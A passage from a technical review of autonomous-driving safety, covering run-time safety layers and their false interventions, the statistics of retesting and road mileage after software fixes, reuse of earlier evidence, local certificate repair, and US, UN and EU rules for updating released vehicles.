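*N* · *D* · *P* · (5*T* + 5*E* + 2*L*) / 12.

*N* is 0 if the path leads to a collision, *D* is 0 if it ends off the road, and *P* is 0 if it brings the car too close to hitting a pedestrian. Any of these zeros rejects the path. *T* is 1 if the time to collision is long enough, *E* measures progress from 0 to 1, and *L* is 1 if the car ends near the centre of a lane. The usual threshold of 0.43 is just above 5/12, so a path that scores 0 on any two of *T*, *E* and *L* always fails. The researchers tried other thresholds on 34 routes:

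| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that timed out | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest setting prevented every collision, but a third of the cars got stuck. Simpler layers had the same problem. On 160 Fail2Drive routes, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8% alone but only 55.6% with a layer that braked whenever another road user came within a calculated safe distance. AutoAgent0 reached 83.8%, largely because it could drive around an obstacle after stopping for it.

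A car can also stay safe while following a bad instruction. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulation that conventional safety layers did not detect faulty high-level commands that made the trip impossible to complete.

Engineers can reduce false interventions by giving a safety layer more information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that runs beside learned driving software. When the layer could use that software's lane information, it identified some falsely detected obstacles as outside the car's lane and eased off the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. However, the layer then relies partly on the software it is supposed to check.

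### When every car gives way

An override that works for one car can cause trouble when several cars use it. Suppose two automated cars meet at a junction without traffic lights. Each car's layer predicts a collision and stops, and then each car waits for the other. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, found that Argus, which most of the same team had built, reduced collisions but made such deadlocks more common:

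| Driving system | Collisions alone | With Argus | With CoSafe | Deadlocks alone | With Argus | With CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

CoSafe moves the decision to a computer beside the road, which receives every automated car's planned path by radio. It checks the next three seconds for cars that will collide, ignore a stop signal or block each other, and then searches for replacement paths that do not conflict. Cars with safe plans continue as before. The computer records which car it told to give way, so that the cars do not swap roles a moment later.

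The team tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight automated cars. Violations fell from 492 to 60 (87.80%), and driving scores rose by 70.03% on average. Each round of intervention took about 80 milliseconds. Coordination was essential, because when each unsafe car chose its own best replacement path, the TCP driving system had 82 collisions, nearly four times as many as with no protection.

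VAD still had more deadlocks with CoSafe than without it, because some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work and CoSafe stopped them all. When radio messages arrived half a second late, TCP's driving score fell from 92.42 to 83.05, still well above its score of 71.35 without CoSafe. The greatest obstacle is probably that CoSafe needs roadside equipment and manufacturers willing to let it direct their cars.

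### Training a layer on development failures

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, used crashes from tests, which engineers would normally investigate for faults, to train a layer that protects the car while it runs. They labelled the last three seconds before each collision as dangerous, along with any moment when the car came within a metre of something. A network learned to recognise these moments and respond with full braking. It then learned gentler corrections by replaying the scenarios through trial and error, with a reward for staying close to the car's original decision and a large penalty for a crash.

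ADReFT replaces the car's command *a* with its own command *a′* only if

*y* > λ and *a* > *a′*,

where *y* is the estimated danger and λ the threshold. Positive commands mean throttle and negative ones mean braking, so the layer can only make the car more cautious. It could not have prevented the junction collision that Guan and Li's edited policy avoided by speeding up.

Cheng and colleagues tested ADReFT in CARLA on Roach, an end-to-end system, and Pylot, a modular one. For comparison, they built a layer that relied on time to collision. Each system faced 200 scenarios in which it had crashed and 200 in which it had driven safely:

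| | Roach, ADReFT | Roach, time to collision | Pylot, ADReFT | Pylot, time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented (of 200) | 181 | 116 | 157 | 84 |
| Safe runs made to fail (of 200) | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

ADReFT prevented many more collisions but also spoiled more safe runs. It added 3.4 milliseconds per frame, compared with 25 for Roach and 89 for Pylot. Nearly half the moments it flagged were not dangerous according to the labels. Cheng and colleagues had set the threshold so that ADReFT would recognise over 95% of dangerous moments, but it recognised about 80% in the tests.

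ADReFT would probably pass the first test of transfer, since it is fast and needs only the planned path and a list of nearby objects. There is no evidence yet on the second, because the collisions came from automated testing tools, not cars in service. A manufacturer could add field failures to the training scenarios if it could reproduce them. *EvoEye* (2026) similarly uses new simulated scenarios to refine a monitor that warns of impending violations. But even with a well-trained layer, the driving software would still plan the same collisions, and the car would depend on the layer to prevent every one.

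### Shared perception errors

Like Guan and Li's gate, a layer cannot respond to a cyclist who is missing from its input. If it reads the same list of objects as the planning code, and the cyclist is not on that list, it will let through a plan that hits her. The ADReFT experiments did not test for this problem because the simulator gave both the driving systems and the layer perfect information.

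The usual answer is to give the layer its own perception. Argus uses a separate network to interpret the camera images, and AutoAgent0's detector adds lidar and radar. Both remained useful with imperfect perception. Substituting perfect information improved Argus's reduction in collisions on the short routes only from 51% to 57%, and raised AutoAgent0's success rate with SparseDriveV2 from 83.4% to 90.3%.

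Separate perception systems can still fail together. Two networks trained on similar images may both fail to recognise a cyclist in rain, and spray on a camera lens affects every network that uses that camera. Wang and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that Argus keeps the car safe, but it assumes accurate perception, so it does not cover these failures. A radar-based layer would be a better safeguard against a camera fault, provided it did not brake for too many harmless reflections.

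### Evidence for the layer, and faults it may hide

The layer is also a new component that can injure someone by braking at the wrong moment or not braking when needed, so the safety case needs to cover it separately. Supporters can reply that a few fixed rules are much easier to check than a large neural network. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a rare example from a real vehicle, tested in a restricted area without traffic. The vehicle's monitor switched off the driving system and alerted a safety driver if, for example, the speed exceeded 40 kilometres per hour.

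Engineers can test a rule like that thoroughly, but it catches few dangers, and a robotaxi has no safety driver to take over. The more capable layers are harder to verify because ADReFT is a neural network and AutoAgent0 relies on a trained detector and a general-purpose AI model. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that practical end-to-end systems will probably need some form of run-time protection, but that the public evidence for their safety is still mainly benchmark results.

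A successful layer may also remove the pressure to repair the underlying fault. If it stops the car for every cyclist the tracking code drops, there are no crashes to investigate, and the manufacturer may not learn of the fault until the layer misses one. But if the car saves the rejected plan, the sensor data and the reason for each takeover, engineers can use them to reproduce the near miss, often before anyone has been hurt.

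Those records can also help improve the driving model. *RoG-DAgger* uses takeovers during training, when an expert planner corrects the model as it drives. The planner needs to take over late enough for the model to experience dangerous situations, but early enough to escape them. *AutoAgent0* proposes training driving models on its interventions. Developers would first have to remove the false alarms, which made up more than a third of the takeovers in the Argus tests, or the model might learn to brake for harmless vans.

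## Testing again after a fix, and reusing earlier evidence

A manufacturer that repairs a fault, or adds a layer to override it, has to test the changed system. A few dozen simulator runs can often show whether the original failure is gone. To find out what else has changed, the manufacturer may have to repeat every test it has. Fatal crashes are so rare that finding out whether the change has affected how often they happen takes hundreds of millions of miles on the road.

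### Clean runs after a fix

Suppose the engineers have rebuilt the late stop in a simulator, and the car stops too close to the cyclist in 20% of runs. The results vary because neither the simulator nor the driving software behaves identically every time. The engineers change the tracking parameter and run the scene again. One clean run is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the old software also passed 80% of the time. If the change had no effect, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be 0.8^13, or 5.5%, and the chance of 14 would be 4.4%. Fourteen clean runs are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate has fallen below 20%.

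The fault may still be there. A change that only cut the failure rate from 20% to 5% would produce 14 clean runs about half the time. To rule out a failure rate *p* with 95% confidence, the engineers need

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

clean runs, and this number grows quickly as *p* falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
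| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Engineers therefore have a good reason to look for a version of the scene that fails more often, or to reload a saved state that fails every time. If every run failed before the fix, a single run without the failure afterward shows that the fix had some effect.

Checking for regressions takes far more simulator time. Suppose the manufacturer has a library of 10,000 scenarios, each five minutes long. Running every scenario 14 times at normal speed would take 486 days on one simulator, or about five days on a hundred. Even then, the engineers would miss about 4% of the regressions that cause a failure in one run out of five, and a larger share of those that cause failures less often.

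Scenarios that already failed occasionally before the change are harder still, because one failure afterwards doesn't show that the change made them worse. The engineers have to compare failure rates, and they need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. Osikowicz and colleagues found that between 31% and 44% of their CARLA scenarios gave varying results. If 3,000 of the 10,000 scenarios varied, running the new version 200 times on each would take a hundred simulators three weeks, even if the manufacturer had kept the old version's results. By chance alone, about 75 of the 3,000 would also appear to have got significantly worse, and somebody would have to investigate them.

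These figures are illustrations, but engineers do complain about the cost of retesting. *SWE-191*, the regression testing section of NASA's software handbook, warns that retesting a whole complex system can be "prohibitively expensive". *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated driving: "Change one parameter and the whole campaign runs again." Any legally required tests add to this cost.

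### Miles without a death

A scenario library contains only situations that somebody thought of or recorded, so the manufacturer also needs evidence from ordinary driving. The same formula applies, with miles in place of runs. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the distance needed without a failure is

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

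Commercial fleets can now cover that distance much sooner. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, a rate that covers 275 million miles in about 137 weeks. A year later, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the fleet was adding 50 million miles a quarter, which shortens the time to about 71 weeks. The chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, said in late October that Waymo's total had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gave a lower figure in August, but that was probably cautious. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and reaching 300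 million by October 2026 would take an average of three million a week, which is consistent with both reported rates.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, because three deaths are expected over that distance. A car ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit. That would take Waymo 44 years at its 2026 rate.

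Less serious outcomes are easier to check because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could show it had beaten that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo drives that far in about a week. A manufacturer can therefore gather useful evidence on injuries soon after a change, but not on deaths.

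### Driving, fixing and driving again

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but a software change may alter it. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the usual statistical methods therefore treat any change to a system or its surroundings as invalidating the earlier evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, likewise accepts a clean record only from an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

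Under that rule, only the most recent of Waymo's 300 million miles count as evidence about the software on the road today. If a company with the same mileage updated every car once every four weeks, each version would cover about 15 million miles. Even if nobody died, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is about 18 times the human rate. The mileage count would then restart at zero with the next version.

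In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to using fixes as proof of safety. Developers are tempted to argue that a car must be getting safer because they have fixed every problem they found. Koopman and colleagues call this approach "fly-fix-fly", after the aerospace practice of operating a system, fixing whatever goes wrong and operating it again. They accept that it can improve a rigorously engineered system that was nearly perfect to begin with, provided the fixes don't change the design much.

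One problem is that if developers can dismiss each failure as fixed or impossible to reproduce, no number of failures in testing would ever show that the car was unsafe. To justify dismissing them, the developers would have to show that they had correctly diagnosed the cause of essentially every failure, which is particularly difficult when the fix is to retrain a network.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Road testing alone can rule this out only if the developers reset the mileage to zero after every fix. Koopman and colleagues accept that engineering analysis can reduce this retesting, but not that developers can assume a fix did no harm.

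They also expect failures to have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many faults that each show up very rarely. Compare two cars that each fail once every 100,000 miles on average. One has ten faults, each causing a failure once in a million miles. The other has a thousand faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million miles. After ten million miles, the first car's developers will almost certainly have seen all ten faults and can fix them. The second car's developers will have seen about 95 of the thousand. Even if they repair all 95 perfectly, the car will still fail about 90% as often as before.

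For the same reason, a falling number of failures during testing is poor evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues conclude in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that nobody should base a safety claim on extrapolating the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the system.

Resetting the count to zero is cautious, but it discards a lot of evidence. If a car has driven 300 million miles safely and its developers change one number, the old record is surely still some evidence that the car is safe. Salako and colleagues argue that small changes can radically reduce reliability but seldom do, so the earlier record remains relevant, though somewhat less so. It is hard to decide how much to discount the old evidence.

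### Choosing which tests to repeat

For tests in a library, engineers usually begin with *change impact analysis*, which means working out what parts of the system a change could affect. They then use the result for *regression test selection*, in which they repeat only the tests that could give a different answer. NASA describes several ways to choose them:

- **Minimisation** picks the fewest tests that still run every changed statement.
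- **Coverage** picks every system test that runs a changed or affected component.
- **"Safe" selection** picks every test for which the old and new programs would produce different outputs.
- **Slicing** traces which statements can affect a particular variable, and so which tests matter.
- **Requirements tracing** picks every test of a requirement that the change touches.

Almost every drive runs the main code of every module in a driving system. With minimisation, engineers might therefore approve the new tracking parameter after one drive along a dry, empty road, while selecting drives by coverage would mean rerunning the entire library.

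Safe selection is more promising. Engineers could feed the detections recorded in each old test into both the old and the new tracking code and compare the outputs. If the outputs match at every step and the new code runs at the same speed, the car would have taken the same actions and received the same images, so the old test result still stands. Recordings are more useful here than for predicting what a changed car would have done, because engineers only need to check whether the outputs ever differ.

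How much retesting this saves depends on the change, and changing one number can require more retesting than changing the rules. Lowering the threshold from ten detections to three makes the tracking code report every new object 0.7 seconds sooner, so the two versions would behave differently in nearly every drive and the engineers would have to repeat nearly every test. Swapping two of the integration rules that ARIEL reorders affects only the drives in which both rules' conditions hold at once, and the engineers could find those by searching the logs.

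Impact analysis relies on engineers knowing which parts of a system depend on each other. It would miss an undocumented connection, such as braking tuned to objects that had been detected ten times. NASA guards against such gaps by requiring engineers to repeat all the safety tests after any change to safety-critical code, even a minor one. The rule also covers other software on the same computer platform. Most of a driving system is safety-critical, so selecting tests would save relatively little under this rule. Engineers could still use test selection to choose which tests to run first, so that they find a bad fix in an hour instead of a week.

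The handbook also advises keeping every test that once revealed a defect. For a system in service, that means permanently adding each reconstructed field failure to the library. Every future version would then have to pass a test that reproduces the late stop.

### Confidence carried over from the old version

Test selection does not help with road mileage, because testers don't choose the traffic the cars meet. Strigini and colleagues have worked for several years on a statistical method for reusing earlier mileage. It is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts from a person's confidence before testing and updates it with the results.

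Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. Engineers rarely have enough evidence to specify one, and choosing one for mathematical convenience can make the result too optimistic. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements that the engineers can defend. Its result is the lowest confidence given by any distribution consistent with those statements.

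Take a car with no earlier version. The engineers want to show that its death rate per mile is at most *p*. They designed it to achieve a much better rate, ε, and before any driving they have confidence θ that they succeeded. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly ε if they succeeded and only just worse than *p* if they did not. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence is

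*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In a worked case from Salako and colleagues, *p* is one death per 100 million miles, ε is one hundredth of that rate, and θ is 90%. The engineers then need 75.5 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. Without the initial 90% confidence, they would need about 300 million. Confidence in the design therefore reduces the required driving by about three quarters, but it must be based on evidence such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar systems.

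Now suppose the engineers fix a fault after a long clean record. They need one more number, φ, which is their confidence that the fix has not made the car less safe. The 2022 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini calls the required assumption *unconditional improvement*. It means that whatever the old version's true failure rate was, the new version is at least as safe with probability φ. If the old version's record is extremely long, the lowest possible confidence in the new version after *n* miles of its own is

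*C* = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This is the earlier formula with φ in place of θ. A long record therefore lets the engineers replace their confidence in the design with their confidence in the fix, which is often higher. With no new miles at all (*n* = 0), *C* is simply φ. Using the same values of *p* and ε, the two formulas give these distances:

| What the engineers start with | Million miles for 95% confidence | Million miles for 99% confidence |
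|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 461 |
| 90% confidence in the design | 75 | 242 |
| Very long clean record, 93% confidence in the fix | 36 | 203 |
| Very long clean record, 95% confidence in the fix | 0 | 167 |
| Very long clean record, 99% confidence in the fix | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that in theory a manufacturer could skip road testing of the new version. The result then depends entirely on φ. They suggest basing φ on how often similar changes that analysis had "proved" safer turned out to do harm. By the formula for clean runs, a company would need 59 comparable fixes, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its fixes do harm. It would also have to show that each of the 59 was harmless, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

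The exact wording of the assumption matters. The 2021 paper by Salako, Strigini and Zhao also studies a weaker version, in which the new system is probably no worse than the old one, but this need not hold for every possible failure rate. Confidence in the new version then rises with the old version's clean mileage up to a point, roughly 500 million miles in their example, and falls after that. This happens because the weaker assumption allows a worst case in which the old version was extremely safe and the new one is not. As the clean record grows, the old version is more likely to have been extremely safe, so the worst case also becomes more likely.

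Salako and colleagues give the repair of a known fault as one example of the stronger kind. The repair prevents some of the old version's failures, whatever its overall failure rate was, but fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Another example is adding an independent safety monitor, since the new system should fail only in a subset of the situations in which the old one did. That argument is sound for a monitor that can only help. It applies less well to the run-time layers for driving, because their false interventions can make a safe drive fail.

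The method also assumes that the system had no failures before the change, but engineers usually fix a released system because it has failed. This is a problem only if the failure is of the kind they are counting. If they count deaths, the late stop does not break the assumption, because it was a near miss. After a fatal crash, the formula above would no longer apply.

Old evidence can be worth much less when the record is short. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They assume 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, because difficult conditions make up 9% of its scenarios instead of 14%. In their example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season replace only about 120 from the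 new one. They leave software updates, the case a manufacturer with a fix needs most, to future work.

Earlier evidence can also mislead if the records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that show how often a safety monitor was wrong but not which kind of error it made. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four missed dangers. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. The missing detail is hard to fill in later, because a safe outcome after the monitor has braked doesn't show whether braking was necessary.

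One member of this research group wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that "strong claims remain hard to prove". *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the method for a more modest purpose, to decide how far a company can extend a new system's operation as its safe record grows.

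### Why retrained networks are harder

Retraining undermines both ways of reusing evidence. Impact analysis depends on separating what has changed from what has not, but retraining can alter the network's response to any image. Engineers can't tell from the code which responses will change, so they have to run the new network on the old images.

A high value of φ is also hard to justify. For a code fix, an engineer can often explain why the new version should fail only where the old one did. No such argument exists for a retrained network, and the regressions measured by Guan and Li, and by You and colleagues, are a reason for doubt. A manufacturer with a careful process might well cause fewer regressions, but it would need its own retraining history to show that 95% of its updates did no harm.

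Retraining can improve a driving network and still make the car less safe. Suppose the network produces 100 dangerous plans per million miles and a separate monitor catches 95 of them. After retraining, the network produces 40, but they are subtler and the monitor catches 30. The car now carries out ten dangerous plans per million miles instead of five. Tests of the network alone would show a large improvement, so engineers have to test it together with the monitor.

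A repair is easier to assess when it limits what changes. Guan and Li's edited policy behaves as the original did while its gate is closed, so engineers could check which old tests open the gate and repeat only those. This is another example of safe selection, and it works because the designers built that limit into the repair.

### Proving only the changed region again

Some researchers try to replace part of the testing with mathematical proof. A test covers one set of conditions, whereas a proof can cover a whole range of them. Ghalan and colleagues did this for small networks that steer a simulated car. They took pairs of images from the same position on the road, for example one in clear weather and one in fog, and blended them:

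*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* · (*x*_fog − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1.

*Bound propagation* passes the entire range of *s* through the network's weights to calculate limits that the steering cannot exceed. If the car stays in its lane at those limits, no blend of the two images can make it leave. Checking only clear weather and full fog was not enough, because one network's worst response lay somewhere in between.

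The calculation takes minutes on a single graphics processor, so engineers could repeat it after every retraining. But the largest of the four networks had 101,888 neurons, and it controlled only the steering, at 20 miles per hour in a simulator. The proof also depends on the exact weights, so a retrained network needs a completely new proof.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, show how to keep most of an old proof. They begin with a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state the system can be in. It has to meet three conditions, where *x* is the current state, *x′* the next one and λ a constant between 0 and 1:

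1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. *B*(*x′*) ≤ λ · *B*(*x*) in every state that is not unsafe.

Together these conditions guarantee that the system never becomes unsafe. *B* starts at or below zero, and by the third condition, if it is at or below zero at one step, it stays there at the next. So *B* never becomes positive, as it would have to in an unsafe state.

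For example, a robot moving along a straight line starts between 0 and 1, covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 5 at each step, and must stay below 10. The function *B*(*x*) = *x* − 8 with λ = 0.9 meets all three conditions. If an obstacle then appears between 2 and 3, the robot will hit it. The certificate no longer holds, because *B* is negative between 2 and 3, where the second condition now requires it to be positive.

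Lv and colleagues don't discard the certificate. They draw a *repair region* around the obstacle by adding a margin. In their own one-dimensional illustration, an obstacle covering [2, 3] with a margin of 1 gives the region [1, 4]. Outside the region, the old controller and the old certificate stay as they are. Inside it, the method tries three remedies in turn:

1. It keeps the controller and looks for a new local certificate, changing only the last layer of the neural network that represents the old one. This makes the search a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.
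2. If no such certificate exists, it adjusts the controller inside the region as well.
3. If that also fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only for the region.

A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid of points and requires a safety margin at each that is large enough to cover the states in between. Finally, it checks where the system enters or leaves the region, because two proofs that are each correct could still fail where they meet.

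The robot needs the second remedy, since its old controller drives straight into the obstacle. If the new controller makes it stop as soon as it enters the region, it halts at or before 1.4, and the local certificate *B*_new(*x*) = *x* − 1.7 is valid. This repair makes the robot safe but prevents it from completing its task, because it never reaches 5.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. The method restored the proof every time, while retraining everything from scratch usually failed to finish within two hours. In the only three runs where retraining succeeded, local repair was about 3, 22 and 26 times faster, an average of 17.3. The slowest first repair took over 15 minutes, while most later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds because the method could reuse the previous repair. After five obstacles,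 the systems earned 16.2% less reward, the score their controllers had learned to maximise.

They also compared the method with a *shield*, a run-time layer that overrides unsafe actions. On one problem with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs, took 573 seconds of computing in total and kept the system safe in 97% of runs. Local repair took 96 seconds and succeeded every time. A permanent change makes sense for an obstacle that stays where it is, but a shield is better suited to obstacles that soon disappear, which include most of what a car has to avoid in traffic.

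These problems are much simpler than driving a road vehicle. One is a pendulum, and another is a toy car in a valley, which can be described completely by its position and speed. A grid with 100 points for each quantity has 10,000 points for two quantities but a trillion for six, and a street with a bus, a van and a cyclist needs many more than six. The method also requires an exact model of how the system moves, and no such model exists for a cyclist's next decision.

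The method repairs the proof after a change in the surroundings, not after a software fault. It also relies on perception to report the new obstacle, so it could not have helped with the late stop. For a manufacturer releasing a fix, the useful part is the check at the region's edge. If engineers could confine a repair to certain situations and prove that the car enters and leaves them safely, the old evidence would remain valid for all other situations. Nobody has yet done this for a complete driving system.

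## What the rules require when a released system is changed

Shaw and colleagues attribute the shortage of work on released systems partly to the expense of retesting after every fix. The rules on changing a released system vary too much to explain that expense. In the United States, a robotaxi company can change its driving software without federal permission, while an aircraft manufacturer in any country needs its aviation authority's agreement.

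To compare the rules, suppose engineers make one small repair by fine-tuning the vision network that misses cyclists seen from the side in rain. The fine-tuned network detects far more of these cyclists. The cameras, computer, message format and operational design domain stay the same.

### United States: no permission, but a duty to report defects

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover such things as brakes, lamps and airbags. No federal standard sets how reliably an automated driving system must detect a cyclist. No federal official has to approve new software before it reaches the cars, so a manufacturer could send out new weights the same evening they are ready.

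A vehicle manufacturer's legal duties when it changes a released system depend on how dangerous the old weights were. Smith explains in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that a manufacturer who finds an unreasonable risk to safety must notify NHTSA and correct it. That correction is a recall even if it is delivered wirelessly. Improving a system that was already reasonably safe is not a recall.

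Federal regulations require the manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of deciding that it affects safety, and to notify owners within 60 days of that report. The manufacturer does not have to wait for either deadline before releasing a fix.

The same file of weights can therefore be a recall remedy or a routine improvement. If the old network missed one crossing cyclist in three in heavy rain, the manufacturer could hardly deny that the car had a safety defect. If it missed one in 10,000 and the radar caught most of those, the manufacturer could argue that the car was already safe enough. Smith notes that people often dispute where the line between the two falls. The manufacturer decides first and has an obvious interest in calling the update a routine improvement, although NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

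No federal rule lists the tests that a fix must pass. NHTSA can investigate a remedy that fails to correct the defect, but only after the remedy is installed in the cars. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Federal guidance may become more detailed. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Possible chapters include safety monitoring and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027.

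### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, which the European Union (2024) defines as a procedure in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant rules. The approval is for a particular design, so it may no longer cover a vehicle that is changed later.

Under the EU's framework law, Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer must tell the authority about changes to the details on file. If no test needs repeating, the authority can issue a *revision*, which updates the file. If the vehicle needs further tests, or the details on the certificate itself change, the approval needs an *extension*. A large enough change requires a new approval.

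Software changes far more often than brakes or headlamps, and separate rules cover those changes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to run a *software update management system*, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority, describes the regulation as audit-based, meaning that assessors examine the manufacturer's procedures and interview the people responsible. The EU has applied the regulation to all new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2024.

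The full 2021 text, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, limits the certificate for these procedures to three years. For every update, the manufacturer has to work out and record:

1. whether the update affects an approved system, or any parameter that the authority used to approve it;
2. whether it adds, alters or enables functions, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification";
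3. whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

The manufacturer also records whether it sought approval, the update's purpose, the vehicles it is for, and confirmation that it passed verification. The regulation does not specify which tests the update must pass.

If the approval still holds, the manufacturer can release the update without waiting for anyone. Otherwise the manufacturer sends it to the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report. Regulation 156 sets no deadline for this decision.

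When software changes lead to an extension of an approval or a new approval, the manufacturer must also change an identification number that inspectors can read electronically. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) shows that each regulation covering a vehicle system defines its own number, so an update to the steering need not change the number for the brakes.

The second item in the list is hard to answer for the retrained network, because engineers would have to rerun the old tests to find out whether the results still apply to the car. A cautious manufacturer would probably submit the new weights to the authority, even though passengers would notice no new function.

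The rules are also awkward to apply to cars that stay on the road long after their model has gone out of production. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software-update provisions to thirteen regulations. A manufacturer could obtain a separate approval for cars already registered, without repeating tests where possible, and could extend an approval to update old cars after production had ended. A UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and asked for a revised document for its January 2027 session.

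### Approving the driving system

Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer handles updates, and other rules cover the safety of the driving system. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets these rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The authority examines the safety argument, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and carries out or witnesses tests.

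Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer must give a unit a new software identification if an update alters its function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The rule for sensors is stricter, because the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to a component of the sensing system, and the authority then assesses the change further. The manufacturer must therefore report even a slightly different camera, but may not have to report new weights for the network that interprets the camera's images, although the weights could easily affect safety more.

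The required tests include one in which the car, travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour, must avoid hitting a cyclist who crosses in plain view at no more than 15 kilometres per hour. A crossing cyclist is seen from the side, so a car with the old network might fail this test in rain, and the repair would bring it back into compliance.

In the approval test with a cyclist hidden behind an obstacle, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by 20 kilometres per hour. The car that stopped late would have passed, because it did not hit the cyclist and the two-metre distance was the manufacturer's own requirement. Approval tests set a minimum, and a manufacturer that repaired only the faults it found through them would leave many others in place.

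If the authority decides that the driving tests need repeating, the manufacturer must test a car on a track and on the road again, because simulation cannot replace these tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, even after approval. To get approval, it must also have processes for dealing with safety gaps found after registration and for updating vehicles where necessary. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the main result is that the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking has ended.

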